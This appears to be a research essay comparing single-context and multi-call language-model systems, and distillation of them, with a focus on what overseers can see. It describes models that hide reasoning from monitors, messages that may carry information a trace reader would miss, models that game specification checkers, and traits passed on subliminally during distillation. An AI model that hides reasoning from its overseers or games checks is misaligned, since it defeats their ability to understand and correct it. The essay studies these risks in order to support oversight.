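Each call to a reasoning model can have its own chain of thought, so the Astra findings apply directly inside a call and weaken the argument that small calls leave little room for hidden work. The model answering a subquestion that would take a person one minute may now be able to do half an hour's worth of human work without writing any of it down. The limits on the call are the information it receives and the reply it can return, and the developer controls both.

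When a program passes only text between separate calls, each call starts without the previous call's internal states, whatever the model's architecture. A single chain of thought carries the reasoning because of how transformers work, and a looped or latent model can escape that constraint. A developer could replace every model in the placebo recipe with a latent reasoner, and the final rule would still receive "yes", "no" or "unclear" for each paragraph. This is the best reason to think that external steps can preserve something that single chains of thought are losing.

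Separating the steps works only if the next call needs the text they produce. The model in the 2023 experiment could answer nearly 80% of the questions with no steps, and a current model would do better. Given the original question about the two bands, it could probably answer without the dates. Truncation sensitivity would then fall because the steps had become unnecessary, even though the program hadn't changed. The 2023 scores therefore aren't a fixed property of the method. To keep the final answer dependent on the record, a developer can withhold the original material from the final call, replace that call with a fixed rule, or use decomposition only for questions that one call can't answer.

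Messages between calls may also be less candid than a private chain. Developers don't usually reward a reasoning model's chain directly, and Korbak and colleagues think this is why it can contain things that training discourages in outputs, such as an intention to cheat. A message to another call is an output, and training has shaped it to look helpful. OpenAI's tests are consistent with this, because its monitors did substantially better with the chain than with actions and outputs alone. One exception was a set of health questions that tested the influence of a patient's opinion. Astra's final answers acknowledged the influence more often than GPT-5.6 Sol's did, but Astra's chains were worse at revealing it. A developer who wants to know what information moved through the system and why a call replied as it did should store both the messages and the chains.

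A model with Astra's control over its text could in principle write messages to satisfy whoever reads the trace. An isolated call is less able to do this because its input may not show which conclusion its reply will support. The suggested-answer test is good evidence for this protection, since calls that never saw the user's opinion could not defer to it. The protection would weaken if developers trained the whole system on final results, because calls that succeed together could gradually develop wording that carries more than its plain meaning. To check for this, a developer can have another model paraphrase each message before passing it on. If the next call does noticeably worse, the original wording carried information that a reader of the trace would have missed.

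## One context against many at equal computing budgets

Isolated calls can give an overseer a more faithful record, but each call works without what the others have read and worked out. In the 2023 experiment, factored decomposition scored about four points below a chain of thought. Researchers nevertheless report gains from many systems that split work between contexts. Several contexts usually produce more text than one, and models tend to answer better when they write more reasoning, so the gains may come from the extra computation. Testing this requires giving both arrangements the same computing budget.

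### The comparison at Stanford

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, ran such an experiment. They call a system with one context a single agent and a system with several contexts a multi-agent system. Their budget is a maximum number of *thinking tokens*, which are the tokens a model writes while it reasons, excluding the prompt and the final answer. The single agent may spend the whole budget in one call. Five multi-agent designs divide it:

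- *Sequential.* A planner breaks the question into ordered steps. A separate worker does each step after reading the earlier workers' outputs, and an aggregator writes the answer.
- *Subtask-parallel.* A planner chooses subtasks that don't depend on each other, and workers do them at the same time.
- *Parallel roles.* Two solvers, a fact extractor and a sceptic all receive the full question.
- *Debate.* Two models answer and criticise each other's answers, and a judge picks one.
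- *Ensemble.* Several workers answer independently, and a judge picks one answer.

The questions came from FRAMES and MuSiQue, two sets in which each question requires a chain of facts, such as a film's director and then the director's birthplace. Tran and Kiela kept only the MuSiQue questions with four links. The prompts included no source documents, so the models had to rely on facts learned in training. The four models were Qwen3-30B, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro. The table gives the average accuracy over all four models and both question sets.

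| Design | 100 tokens | 500 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 29.0% | 39.0% | 41.8% | 42.6% |
| Sequential | 36.4% | 37.6% | 37.9% | 38.7% |
| Subtask-parallel | 32.2% | 34.2% | 36.9% | 39.9% |
| Parallel roles | 36.3% | 36.5% | 38.1% | 42.3% |
| Debate | 37.0% | 38.0% | 38.8% | 42.0% |
| Ensemble | 28.0% | 31.0% | 33.3% | 42.0% |

From 500 tokens upwards, the single agent has the highest average score. Its closest counterpart is the sequential design, which also reasons in series but passes messages between contexts. At 1,000 tokens, the sequential design scores about four points lower. The gap is widest for the DeepSeek model on MuSiQue, where the single agent gets 40.7% right and the sequential design 32.0%. The single agent also uses fewer tokens there (519 compared with 788).

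Several multi-agent designs nearly catch up with the single agent at a budget of 10,000 tokens, but the budget is only a cap, and these designs used much more of it than the single agent did. With Qwen3 on FRAMES, the single agent and the ensemble both scored 26.3%, but the single agent used an average of 1,307 thinking tokens and the ensemble used 5,571.

### Budgets that did not hold

At 100 tokens the ranking changes, and three of the multi-agent designs beat the single agent by seven or eight points. Tran and Kiela set this budget aside because it leaves no room for useful reasoning in any design. Another reason to discount it is that most of the sequential design's lead comes from the two Gemini models on FRAMES, and Google's interface treats a requested thinking budget as a guide, not a limit. At a nominal 100 tokens, Gemini 2.5 Pro's reported thinking tokens were 84 for the single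 agent and 281 for the sequential design, which scored 65.4% to the single agent's 36.8%. With the Qwen and DeepSeek models, which kept almost exactly to their budgets, the sequential design led by only 0.7 to 3.4 points.

Google's token counts also don't match the visible text. With a cap of 10,000 tokens on MuSiQue, Gemini 2.5 Flash reported almost the same number of thinking tokens for the single agent (1,687) and the sequential design (1,681). But the sequential design's visible reasoning was nearly three times as long, at about 977 tokens compared with about 359. Tran and Kiela could match only the budgets they requested. The Qwen and DeepSeek results are therefore more reliable, and in those the single agent led the sequential design by 2.7 to 8.7 points at 1,000 tokens.

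The single agent did not always win above 100 tokens either. On FRAMES with Gemini 2.5 Pro and a 500-token budget, the sequential design and debate both scored 66.0% and the single agent scored 60.0%. Debate was also often ahead with the same model on MuSiQue, though at a cap of 5,000 tokens its reported thinking-token count was about three times the single agent's. Some of the published 95% intervals don't contain the accuracy they were reported for, so differences of a point or two mean little.

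Tran and Kiela also removed the cap and ran five versions of Gemini on MuSiQue. On four of them, the single agent and the sequential design scored within 0.3 points of each other (49.1% and 48.9% with Gemini 3 Pro Preview). This suggests that a developer who wants separate steps might lose almost nothing by using separate contexts, given a strong model and plenty of tokens. The evidence is weakened by the Gemini 2.5 Flash result, where the gap closed mainly because the single agent scored lower without a cap than it had with 10,000 tokens.

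Splitting reasoning across several contexts can lose a correct answer. In an analysis of 1,175 MuSiQue questions with Gemini 2.5 Flash, only the single agent was right on 124 questions, and only the sequential design was right on 72. The sequential design considered about twice as many people, places and other candidates, which sometimes helped it find an answer that the single agent had missed. But in 23 of the 124 questions it got wrong, the right answer appeared in its reasoning but not in its final reply.

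### What the data-processing argument proves

Tran and Kiela explain the single agent's advantage with the *data-processing inequality*, a theorem of information theory. Let Y be the right answer, C everything in the single agent's context, and M the messages that pass between contexts in a multi-agent system. The argument has four steps:

1. The workers compute their messages from the context, so M = g(C), possibly with some randomness in g.
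2. Someone who already knows C therefore learns nothing more about Y from M. If I(Y; X) is the *mutual information*, meaning how much knowing X reduces the uncertainty about Y, then I(Y; M) ≤ I(Y; C).
3. Take the best possible method of predicting Y from M. Anyone who has C can first compute M and then apply that same method, with the same rate of error.
4. The lowest achievable error from C is therefore no higher than the lowest achievable error from M, or Pₑ(C) ≤ Pₑ(M).

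In the placebo recipe, C is the whole paper and M is a "yes", "no" or "unclear" for each paragraph. A person with the whole paper could write down those replies and apply the recipe's rule, so they can do at least as well as someone who has only the replies. The person with the paper can do better if the evidence is spread over two paragraphs and neither settles the question by itself.

The theorem compares the best possible predictors, which may use unlimited computation, and its proof doesn't include a token budget. Tran and Kiela acknowledge that a real model can also overlook a fact in its context, so that it effectively works from a degraded version of C. The inequality doesn't establish whether a degraded context is better or worse than a good set of messages.

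The inequality also can't explain their own results. In the experiment, the aggregator received the original question Q along with the workers' outputs, and the models had no source of information except Q and what they had learned in training. Neither the single agent's reasoning R nor the messages M could add any information about the answer:

I(Y; Q, R) = I(Y; Q) = I(Y; Q, M)

An ideal predictor would need only the question, so it would do equally well with one context or many. Chains of thought help real models because those models need room to compute, but they would not help an ideal predictor, since they are computed from the question. The single agent's lead must therefore come from practical losses when several agents share the work, such as a poor plan, repeated work, or an aggregator whose instructions forbid it to solve the question itself.

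Another limit applies when workers fetch new information. If a worker searches the web and finds W, its message is g(C, W), which can contain more information about Y than C did. The comparison then depends on how many useful searches each arrangement can make with the same computing budget.

For an overseer, some loss of information is deliberate, as with the placebo recipe's final rule, which receives only the replies.

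### Written reasoning in one context

The single agent in this experiment still writes out its reasoning. Tran and Kiela call that reasoning latent because it stays inside one chain, but it is text, unlike the numerical states inside a network. Their result supports one long chain of thought over several short ones, but it isn't evidence for a distilled network that answers without written steps.

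If anything, the figures suggest that a model loses more by writing out less of its reasoning than by dividing it among agents. Cutting the single agent's budget from 1,000 tokens to 100 lowered its average by nearly 13 points, while switching to the sequential design with the same 1,000 tokens lowered it by four. The comparison is rough because Tran and Kiela did not train the models to manage with less text.

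Reasoning in one context can also replace much of what several contexts provide. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Reasoning* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a single 7-billion-parameter model. When the model answered directly, revising its first answer added 6.1 points on hard arithmetic questions, and planning first added 8.5 on programming tasks. When the model reasoned before answering, three workflows changed its scores by −1.4, +1.5 and −4.3 points on three sets of tasks. The study did not match computing budgets, so the workflows brought little or no gain even with more computation.

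### Long inputs

A model can miss information in a text that fits in its context. OOLONG tests this with questions that depend on nearly every line of a long input, because the model must label the lines by meaning before counting them. Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025), in *Recursive Language Models*, used it to test keeping the text out of the model's context. Their program stores the text as a variable in a programming environment and gives the model the text's length, its opening and instructions for accessing the rest. The model then writes code that examines pieces of the text and can also call another model on each piece, for example once per line in a loop.

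One version ran without these further calls, which helps separate the effect of storing the text externally from that of using additional contexts. The main model was GPT-5, and the further calls went to the cheaper GPT-5-mini. Each cell gives the score and, where available, the average cost per question.

| Task | GPT-5 alone | Text stored outside, no further calls | With further calls |
|---|---|---|---|
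| Questions about program code | 24.0 ($0.13) | 58.0 ($0.18) | 62.0 ($0.11) |
| Research across 1,000 documents | 0.0 | 88.0 ($0.44) | 91.3 ($0.99) |
| OOLONG | 44.0 ($0.14) | 36.0 ($0.37) | 56.0 ($0.43) |
| OOLONG-Pairs | 0.1 ($0.16) | 43.9 ($0.69) | 58.0 ($0.33) |

On the first two tasks, storing the text outside the model's context accounts for nearly all of the gain. GPT-5 alone scored zero on the research questions because their 6 to 11 million tokens don't fit in its context. The further calls matter most on OOLONG, where they raised the score by 20 points. Zhang and colleagues saw the reason when testing another model, whose program could judge the meaning of each line with further calls but fell back on keyword rules without them.

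The budgets here are unequal, and on OOLONG the full method cost three times as much as GPT-5 alone. On OOLONG-Pairs, which asks about pairs of entries, the version with further calls scored higher and cost half as much as the version without them. That is better evidence for separate contexts than a gain that required extra spending, though it comes from only 20 questions.

Letting the called models make their own calls has mixed effects. With GPT-5, three levels of calls raised the OOLONG-Pairs score to 76.0. With Qwen3-Coder, a second level lowered the OOLONG score from 48.0 to 26.0, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to syntax errors that spread to the lower calls. Wang (2026), in *Think, But Don't Overthink*, reproduced the method with two other models and found that one level improved accuracy on complex tasks but a second level lowered it. Using the method on simple retrieval also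 lowered accuracy. In one of Wang's examples, the running time rose from 3.6 to 344.5 seconds.

Code that divides a text can be easy to oversee, since a few lines may show that the program applied the same question to every entry. But those lines do not show the reasoning behind each answer. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) describes a child call that solves its subproblem in its own context and returns only the answer to its parent. The trace must therefore also store the child contexts for an overseer to see that reasoning.

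Tran and Kiela tested a different kind of degradation by damaging the model's own thinking text before it answered. When they replaced 70% of Qwen3's thinking tokens with random ones, the single agent scored 20.0% on MuSiQue and the sequential design 22.5%, reversing their usual order. But the single agent stayed ahead when they added irrelevant sentences, which are closer to what a long document contains. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about long inputs.

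### Independent searches and strict sequences

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared one agent with four multi-agent designs on six kinds of tasks that require interacting with an environment, such as a website or a computer. They ran 260 combinations of model, design and task, with the same tools and the same limit on total iterations.

The largest gain came in financial analysis. A single agent averaged 34.9%, while workers directed by an orchestrator averaged 63.1%, a relative gain of 80.8%. The single agent searched for news and then for company filings, and ran out of turns before it had looked widely enough. Several workers could search different sources at once. The data-processing argument doesn't apply because the workers fetched new information.

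The largest losses came in PlanCraft, where agents make objects in Minecraft. To build a wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the materials into place and crafted the object in three turns. An orchestrator assigned the recipe, the inventory and the crafting to three workers, although the first two jobs were unnecessary. The single agent scored 56.8%, and all four multi-agent designs scored 39% to 70% lower in relative terms.

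On the other four tasks the differences were mostly smaller. The best design gained 9% on web research, and all four designs lost slightly on software repairs. Kim and colleagues found that extra agents tend to hurt performance once a single agent solves more than about 45% of a task. With only six kinds of task, it is hard to separate the effect of this threshold from that of the tasks' structure. PlanCraft, for example, is both strictly sequential and above the threshold.

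Kim and colleagues report that errors grow 17.2-fold when workers act independently and 4.4-fold under an orchestrator that checks them. These numbers estimate the extra work that coordination failures cause. The share of failed tasks rose much less, to between 1.1 and 1.3 times the single agent's. The paper matched budgets by iterations, not tokens, and the multi-agent designs had coordination overheads of 58% to 515%, so part of the gain in finance may reflect extra computation.

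### Subgoals that a program can check

Separate contexts have another use when a program can check whether each piece is right. Suppose a task has n dependent steps and a model gets each one right with probability p, independently of the others. The probability that it completes the task without an error is pⁿ. At p = 0.999, that is 37% for a thousand steps and practically zero for a million.

If a perfect checker rejects every wrong step and a new call retries it from the same clean input, the program needs n/p calls on average, or about 1,001,000 for a million steps. But if the checker misses even one wrong step in a thousand, the chance of completing a million steps without an error is again only 37%. A single context could also check its work and retry, but it would fill up with failed attempts.

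Mathematical proof has checkers of this quality. In *WybeCoder*, Gloeckle, Bakšys and colleagues (2026) built a system in which a language model writes a program together with a proof that the program meets its specification. Lean, a proof checker, accepts or rejects the proof. In one arrangement, a single agent writes everything and revises it in response to Lean's error messages. In the other, the system gives each unproved statement to a separate prover. A prover can request a change to the program if its statement seems false, and proofs that still apply carry over to the new version.

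On the Verina benchmark, Claude 4.5 Opus solved 74.1% of the tasks with single agents and 66.7% with subgoals. GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet also did better with single agents, and only Gemini 3 Pro did better with subgoals (57.7% to 55.6%). The subgoal runs were allowed more calls per task, up to 1,024 (128 provers with 8 calls each), compared with 512 for single agents (16 attempts of 32 calls each). When Gloeckle and colleagues compared the two arrangements by calls actually made, which one did better still depended on the model.

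Subgoals help by letting the system make use of a larger budget. With GPT-5, once a single agent had made 22 calls, starting a second, independent attempt was a better use of further calls than continuing the first. With subgoals, that point came after 1,200 calls. Calls differ in length, so this does not compare the systems at equal tokens, but it suggests that separate contexts help mainly on tasks too large for one agent to finish. Gloeckle and colleagues also found the subgoal system's progress easy to interpret, because a reader can see which statements have proofs and which one forced a change.

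A checker tests only what the specification covers. In early runs, many of GPT-5's programs met the specification by wrapping a ready-made calculation instead of implementing the requested algorithm. After Gloeckle and colleagues added a second model to reject these programs, the subgoal system's success rate fell from 75.1% to 51.9%.

People also had to help with the hardest split. No model verified Heapsort, a standard sorting algorithm, when given the whole task at once. After people divided it into three routines and specified what each should do, the subgoal system and Claude 4.5 Opus verified it using 357 subagents. People divided Quicksort and Mergesort in a similar way, but one routine in each remained unproved.

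Human advice made a similar difference on LongCoT-mini, a set of problems made up of many dependent subproblems. GPT-5.2 solved 38.7% alone and 50.6% with Zhang and colleagues' recursive method. But when it chose its own way to divide the work, its score on mathematics fell from 26.0% to 5.6%. With hints about how to divide the problems, it reached 32.0% on mathematics and 65.6% overall. Some of that gain may come from running code, since Zhang and colleagues report no version without further model calls for these problems. Still, the fall in mathematics shows that a system can lose much of its accuracy when the model divides a problem poorly.

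### Choosing between one context and many

These experiments differ in models, budgets and measures, so the table shows tendencies rather than thresholds. The last row comes from the suggested-answer test in the 2023 experiment.

| Feature of the task | Usually better | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The material fits easily in one context, and each step uses the details of earlier ones | One context with written reasoning | Tran and Kiela: a lead of about 4 points over the sequential design at 1,000 tokens |
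| A few actions in a strict order | One context | Kim and colleagues: relative losses of 39–70% from splitting |
| A long input with the answer in a few places | One main context, with the text stored outside it | Zhang and colleagues: further calls added only 3–4 points |
| A long input in which every line needs a judgement | Many contexts | Zhang and colleagues: further calls added 20 points on OOLONG |
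| Several sources to search independently | Many contexts under an orchestrator | Kim and colleagues: a relative gain of 80.8% in finance |
| Exact checks for each subgoal and a large budget | Many contexts, with some models | Gloeckle and colleagues: subgoals kept improving up to 1,200 calls |
| An overseer must rule out the influence of some information | Many contexts, with that information withheld | Calls that never saw a user's suggestion could not defer to it |

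## Experiments that train the steps into one network

Researchers have distilled multi-call procedures, debates between models and single chains of thought. On some tasks the trained network (the student) matched or beat its teacher, and on others it kept almost nothing. Some students still write out a full solution for an overseer to read, while others write only a verdict.

### Training a model on its own slower answers

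Yu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Distilling System 2 into System 1*, ran an early version of the experiment at Meta. They borrow two terms from psychology. *System 1* is a model that answers directly, and *System 2* is any procedure in which the model first writes intermediate text, in one call or several. Their method has four steps:

1. Run the System 2 procedure on questions whose answers nobody has supplied.
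2. Repeat each run and keep only the questions on which the answers agree.
3. Discard the intermediate text.
4. Fine-tune the same model on the questions and final answers.

The teacher and the student are both Llama-2-70B-chat, an open model from 2023. The experiment therefore resembles one round of Christiano's scheme, with a fixed program in place of the human.

Yu and colleagues used agreement between runs in place of an answer key. For questions with a short answer, they took the majority answer and dropped the question if there was no majority. When the model had to choose between two texts, they swapped the order of the texts and required the same winner both times. A procedure that makes the same mistake every time would pass both checks.

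One task was to join the last letters of some words, so that "Edgar Bob" gives "rb". Another was to say whether a coin was still heads up after a series of people each did or didn't flip it. Both used Rephrase and Respond, in which one call rewrites the question in more detail and another answers the rewritten question.

| Llama-2-70B-chat | Last letters | Tokens written | Coin flips | Tokens written |
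|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 30.0% | 27.1 | 56.1% | 61.9 |
| Two calls | 44.5% | 41.5 | 77.2% | 112.4 |
| After training on the two-call answers | 98.0% | 25.5 | 75.7% | 50.3 |
| After training on its own direct answers | 69.5% | 24.4 | 54.5% | 30.4 |

On the letters task, the student more than doubled its teacher's score. The filter explains some of this, because the teacher's 44.5% is the score of a single run, while the student was trained on majority answers from eight runs. But the student reached 87.5% even without the filter. When Yu and colleagues trained the model on its own direct answers, filtered in the same way, its score rose from 30.0% to 69.5%, so more than half of the 68-point gain did not require a second call. The model could already do the task some of the time, and much of the gain probably came from practice at a narrow exercise. The test was also narrow,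 with 200 questions built from the same list of 1,200 words as the training set.

The coin flips are a better test of whether a student keeps what the extra call adds. Training on direct answers did not help, but training on the two-call answers kept 19.6 of the 21.1 points and cut the length of the output by more than half. A yes-or-no answer doesn't need 50 tokens, so the student may still have written a sentence or two of working. The rewritten question is the only text that certainly disappeared.

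A developer who read the rewritten questions could notice that the model needed the word "flip" explained and fix the prompt for free. Adding a short clarification, such as "Flip means reverse", raised the direct score from 56.1% to 66.8%, about half the gain from the second call. Once the rewriting step is trained into the network, developers can no longer read the rewritten questions and notice the misunderstanding that way.

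### A bias that the first call used to remove

Yu and colleagues also distilled System 2 Attention, which uses two model calls. The first rewrites the input to remove opinions and irrelevant material, and the second answers from the rewritten version. They tested it on trivia questions containing biased information that can pull a model towards a wrong answer. The model got 51.6% of these right when it answered directly, 76.0% with two calls and 81.3% after distillation. The distilled model wrote 56 tokens per question, compared with 147 for the two calls.

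The distilled model is more accurate and cheaper to run than the two-call system, but its protection against bias is harder to check. In the two-call system, the answering call should never receive the opinion, and an overseer can confirm this by reading the rewritten question. The distilled model receives the opinion every time and has learned to disregard it, which it evidently does on most questions from the collection it trained on. A new kind of pressure might still sway it, and an overseer would have no intermediate text in which to look for that influence.

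### A judge that gives only its verdict

The largest saving came from Branch-Solve-Merge, a procedure for judging which of two replies to a user is better. One model call lists criteria suited to the request, separate calls score the replies on each criterion, and the program averages the scores. Yu and colleagues ran it on 19,672 pairs of replies from Open Assistant, a public collection of conversations. They kept the pairs whose winner stayed the same when the order of the replies was swapped, and trained the model to name the winner immediately.

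| Judge | Agreement with people | Verdict changes when the order does | Tokens written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 32.0% | 56.7% | 4 |
| Branch-Solve-Merge | 49.1% | 30.4% | 2,117.8 |
| Distilled | 58.4% | 12.2% | 4 |

The distilled judge wrote about 1/530 as much text as its teacher and agreed with people more often. Its steadier verdicts are partly due to the selection, which kept only training examples where the order of the answers made no difference. The selection did not reward agreement with people, so that improvement is more impressive. Agreement also rose on MT-bench, a different set of questions, from 64.5% with the full procedure to 72.4% with the distilled judge.

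The distilled judge outputs four tokens, which leave room for the verdict but not for the criteria or the separate scores. If the composed judge picks a reply because it is long, a reader may find a high score for thoroughness and a low one for accuracy. Developers can still measure how often the distilled judge is wrong without seeing its reasons, because people can compare its verdicts with their own. The judge is therefore a reasonable candidate for distillation inside a larger system that keeps its other steps, provided nobody needs to contest an individual verdict.

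### The method failed on word problems

The same method failed on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths word problems. The model solved 52.8% of them when it wrote out a chain of thought of about 270 tokens. Yu and colleagues then trained it on 7,461 questions, each paired with the majority answer from ten chains of thought but none of the reasoning. The trained model solved 7.1% without a chain of thought, slightly less than the 7.6% it had solved before this training when prompted with eight examples that gave only the answers. A majority vote over ten of the trained model's answers raised its score to only 7.4%.

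Wrong training answers are unlikely to be the main reason for the failure, although only 57% of the answers were right. On the letters task, the student learned well from unfiltered answers, more than half of which were probably wrong. The student more likely failed because each word problem needs several calculations in sequence, and a model that answers immediately has to do all of them internally. The failure is specific to this model and training method. GPT-6 Astra's results on competition problems suggest that networks can now do much more maths without writing out the steps.

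A distilled network's accuracy on one kind of question does not reliably predict its accuracy on another. The same base model and training method produced one student that judged replies better than its teacher and another that lost nearly all its ability to do arithmetic.

### Training one agent on a debate

In *AgentArk*, Luo, Jin and colleagues (2026) distilled the combined reasoning of five copies of a teacher model into smaller students. The copies answered each question separately, then read each other's reasoning and revised their own for up to three rounds. The main teacher, Qwen3-32B, had 32 billion parameters, and the students had between 0.6 and 8 billion. The training questions had known answers, so Luo and colleagues could use another model to discard solutions that reached the wrong one, which left about two million solutions to 342,000 questions.

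They tried three ways of training the student:

- *Reasoning-enhanced fine-tuning.* The student learns to reproduce a successful written solution and its answer.
- *Data augmentation.* A larger model picks up to three correct solutions that take different routes, and the student learns to reproduce all of them.
- *Process-aware distillation.* A separate reward model learns to score individual steps, with higher scores for steps that fit the debate's consensus. The student then writes several solutions to a problem, and reinforcement learning favours the ones whose steps score above the group's average.

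The step scores in process-aware distillation don't come from people. A mistake that most of the debaters shared could earn a high score.

Luo and colleagues report that, on average, the students improved by 4.8% over the same models without the training and did "only slightly worse" than the debate. Individual results varied widely. The table below gives GSM8K scores for students that trained on GSM8K debates and for a version that learned from correct answers alone.

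| Student | Before training | Answers only | Reasoning copied | Several solutions copied | Steps rewarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 88.2% | 81.4% | 86.7% | 87.1% | 89.1% |
| Llama3-8B | 75.3% | 63.6% | 75.8% | 77.8% | 76.9% |
| Gemma-7B | 51.1% | 56.6% | 63.2% | 66.3% | 63.1% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 69.1% | 59.6% | 69.7% | 70.8% | 70.4% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 41.9% | 37.9% | 39.0% | 48.7% | 42.8% |

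Training on answers alone lowered every student's score by 4 to 12 points, except Gemma-7B's. Yu and colleagues found the same weakness in older models. Training on written solutions helped more, but Qwen3-8B gained less than a point from the best method and got worse with the other two.

It is also hard to tell how much of the gain came from the debate. The teacher was a larger model, and a student can learn from a larger model's solutions even without a debate. In one comparison on GSM8K, Luo and colleagues found that a student improved by 0.99% when it learned from its own solutions without debate, and by 1.62% with process-aware distillation. Most of the benefit in that test was therefore available without other agents.

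MedMCQA, a set of multiple-choice questions from medical exams, gave nearly the opposite result. Training on its answers alone raised Gemma-7B from 49.3% to 57.1%, while the best of the three reasoning methods reached 50.8% when trained on the same set. The two smallest Qwen students also did better with answers alone, by four or five points, and the best results for the two 8-billion-parameter students were about equal. Medical questions depend more on knowing a fact than on a series of calculations, so the student loses less by training without the steps. Deciding whether one paragraph describes a placebo is probably more like answering a medical question than a mathematical one, which fits the good score of Ought's keyword search. If so, a developer could distil that step with little effort.

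### What the training cost and what the student still writes

Training an 8-billion-parameter student to copy reasoning took about six hours on one H100, an Nvidia data-centre chip. Training it to copy several solutions took eight hours. Process-aware distillation took about 20 hours on eight chips, or 160 chip-hours, of which the reward model used 64.

None of these figures includes the debates. With five agents and up to three rounds, 342,000 questions require as many as 5.1 million replies from the teacher, before any summaries. In the break-even calculation, these replies count toward the compute for producing the examples, which may well exceed the compute for training. After training, the student answers each question with one generation, where the debate needed up to 15, and it is at most a quarter of the teacher's size.

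That one generation still contains reasoning. Luo and colleagues write that the student can emulate a debate "within a single forward pass", which normally means one trip through the network, enough to produce a single token. But in their printed example, the student is asked how many eggs Cindy has if she has 5 green ones, twice as many blue, one fewer pink than blue and a third as many yellow as pink. It writes out four numbered steps, adds 5, 10, 9 and 3, and answers 27. The student is a model with a better chain of thought, which an overseer can read.

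Training removed the separation between the agents. In a debate, each of the five agents first answers without seeing the others' answers, so agreement among them is some evidence that the answer is right, though weaker than it looks because they share a model. An overseer can also see which agents changed their answers and which argument came just before each change. The student writes a single solution, which gives an overseer no separate answers to compare and no record of those changes.

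The student's text may also look more careful than the reasoning behind it. Luo and colleagues had another language model rate 100 solutions per dataset. Process-aware distillation raised the rating for checking intermediate results from 2.41 to 4.07, and for coherence from 1.88 to 3.96. These ratings measure how the text reads. A student trained on well-checked solutions could write that a result is correct without checking it, because such solutions usually contain that sentence. A corruption test like the one Radhakrishnan and colleagues ran would help show whether the checks affect the student's answers.

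Training a student on more solutions doesn't necessarily teach it more. In *Overtaught, Underlearned*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied recorded discussions between GPT-4, Claude 2 and Bard on 1,000 training questions for each of four tasks. Many of the correct solutions repeated one another, and after training, the students still missed some questions for which the discussion had contained a correct solution. Zhou and colleagues therefore trained the student on a smaller set of representative solutions. They then tested it by itself on the training questions and used the stored discussions to write new lessons, mainly about what it had missed.

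The first stage used nearly 40% fewer examples and left one student, Mistral-7B, with an average of 69.4% on held-out questions, compared with 69.8% for an older method that used every correct solution. Returning to the discussions raised the average to 74.3%. Most of the improvement over the older method came from keeping the record after the first round of training and using it to fix particular failures. Developers who intend to distil a system therefore still have a practical reason to store its traces.

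### Compressing a chain into internal states

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *System-1.5 Reasoning*, removed the written solution as well. They trained a student to pass an internal state from one reasoning step to the next without writing any tokens in between. The student learned from a teacher that writes a chain of thought, and training penalised differences between the teacher's and the student's internal states as each produced the answer.

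In the last stage they added shortcuts. A transformer normally sends each state through its whole stack of layers at every step. Wang and colleagues gave each layer a small *router*, which looks at the state h and outputs a score R(h) between 0 and 1. If f is the full layer, g a cheap substitute and λ a threshold that the developer sets, the layer's output is

g(h) if R(h) > λ, and f(h) otherwise

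When the router chooses g, the state leaves the stack and continues from the same layer in the next step, so the model skips the remaining layers of the current step and the early layers of the next.

To train the routers to choose which steps get the full computation, Wang and colleagues split each written chain into subquestions. They encouraged early exits for subquestions that stand alone and deeper processing for those that combine earlier answers. The training data therefore contains a decomposition similar to one of Ought's recipes. The finished model uses this decomposition to allocate computation but never prints any of it.

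On GSM8K, accuracy was 46.94% with the written chain, which took 26 steps before the answer. The compressed version reached 46.66% in 2 steps and ran 20.27 times as fast. The other measurements make this speed-up plausible, since one-thirteenth as many steps, each with about half the arithmetic, would allow roughly a 25-fold gain. On a harder version of the same problems, accuracy was again almost unchanged (38.28% compared with 38.32%), and the speed-up was about 12-fold.

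The largest reported speed-up, nearly 56-fold, is on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions. This result should count for little because both versions scored about 48%, which is no better than guessing, so there was no successful reasoning for the compression to preserve.

The GSM8K result qualifies the failure at Meta. Yu and colleagues gave their student only questions and answers, and expected it to reply at once. The student in System-1.5 had extra internal steps to compute in, and it learned from a teacher's states as well as from answers. With that help, it could still do sequential arithmetic without written reasoning. But Wang and colleagues used very small models, GPT-2 with 124 million parameters and a Llama model with 1 billion, and more than half of the answers were wrong with or without written reasoning. The 20-fold saving with no loss of accuracy may not hold for a large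 model on difficult work.

This removes the steps from an overseer's view more completely than any of the other experiments. AgentArk's developers trained its students to show their working, so an overseer can at least ask for it. Here the working exists only as numbers. Ferreira and colleagues tested the best available tools for reading such states on CODI, one of the methods that System-1.5 outperformed, and found that the tools became less reliable on unfamiliar questions.

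### Behaviour that the student inherits

Accuracy tests measure the behaviour that the developer wanted to transfer, but a student can acquire other things too. Luo and colleagues warn that students may inherit biased or misleading reasoning from their teachers, including persuasive but unsound arguments, and recommend auditing students before release. Their own filter checked only the final answers, so it could let such arguments through. For example, it would pass a solution with two errors that cancel out.

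An experiment from 2025 suggests that reading the training examples and removing the bad ones is not always enough. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes how Cloud and colleagues prompted a teacher model to be obsessed with cats and then had it continue sequences of numbers, which didn't mention cats. They fine-tuned a student on the numbers alone, and in some cases it took on the obsession, naming the cat as its favourite animal and producing lines such as "Purrfect! Cats, of course!" Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably with GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models and also showed it in a small Qwen model. Other researchers later reproduced it with a small Gemma model.

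The trait in this experiment came from a prompt, and composed systems contain many prompts that give a call a temporary role. For example, one call may be instructed to argue for a weak position so that another can attack it. While the steps stay external, the instruction is visible in the trace and applies only to that call. If a developer trains a network on the outputs of such calls, the network might pick up some of the role, which would then affect every later answer. No experiment here tested this with a real decomposition, but someone reading the outputs would miss this kind of transfer.

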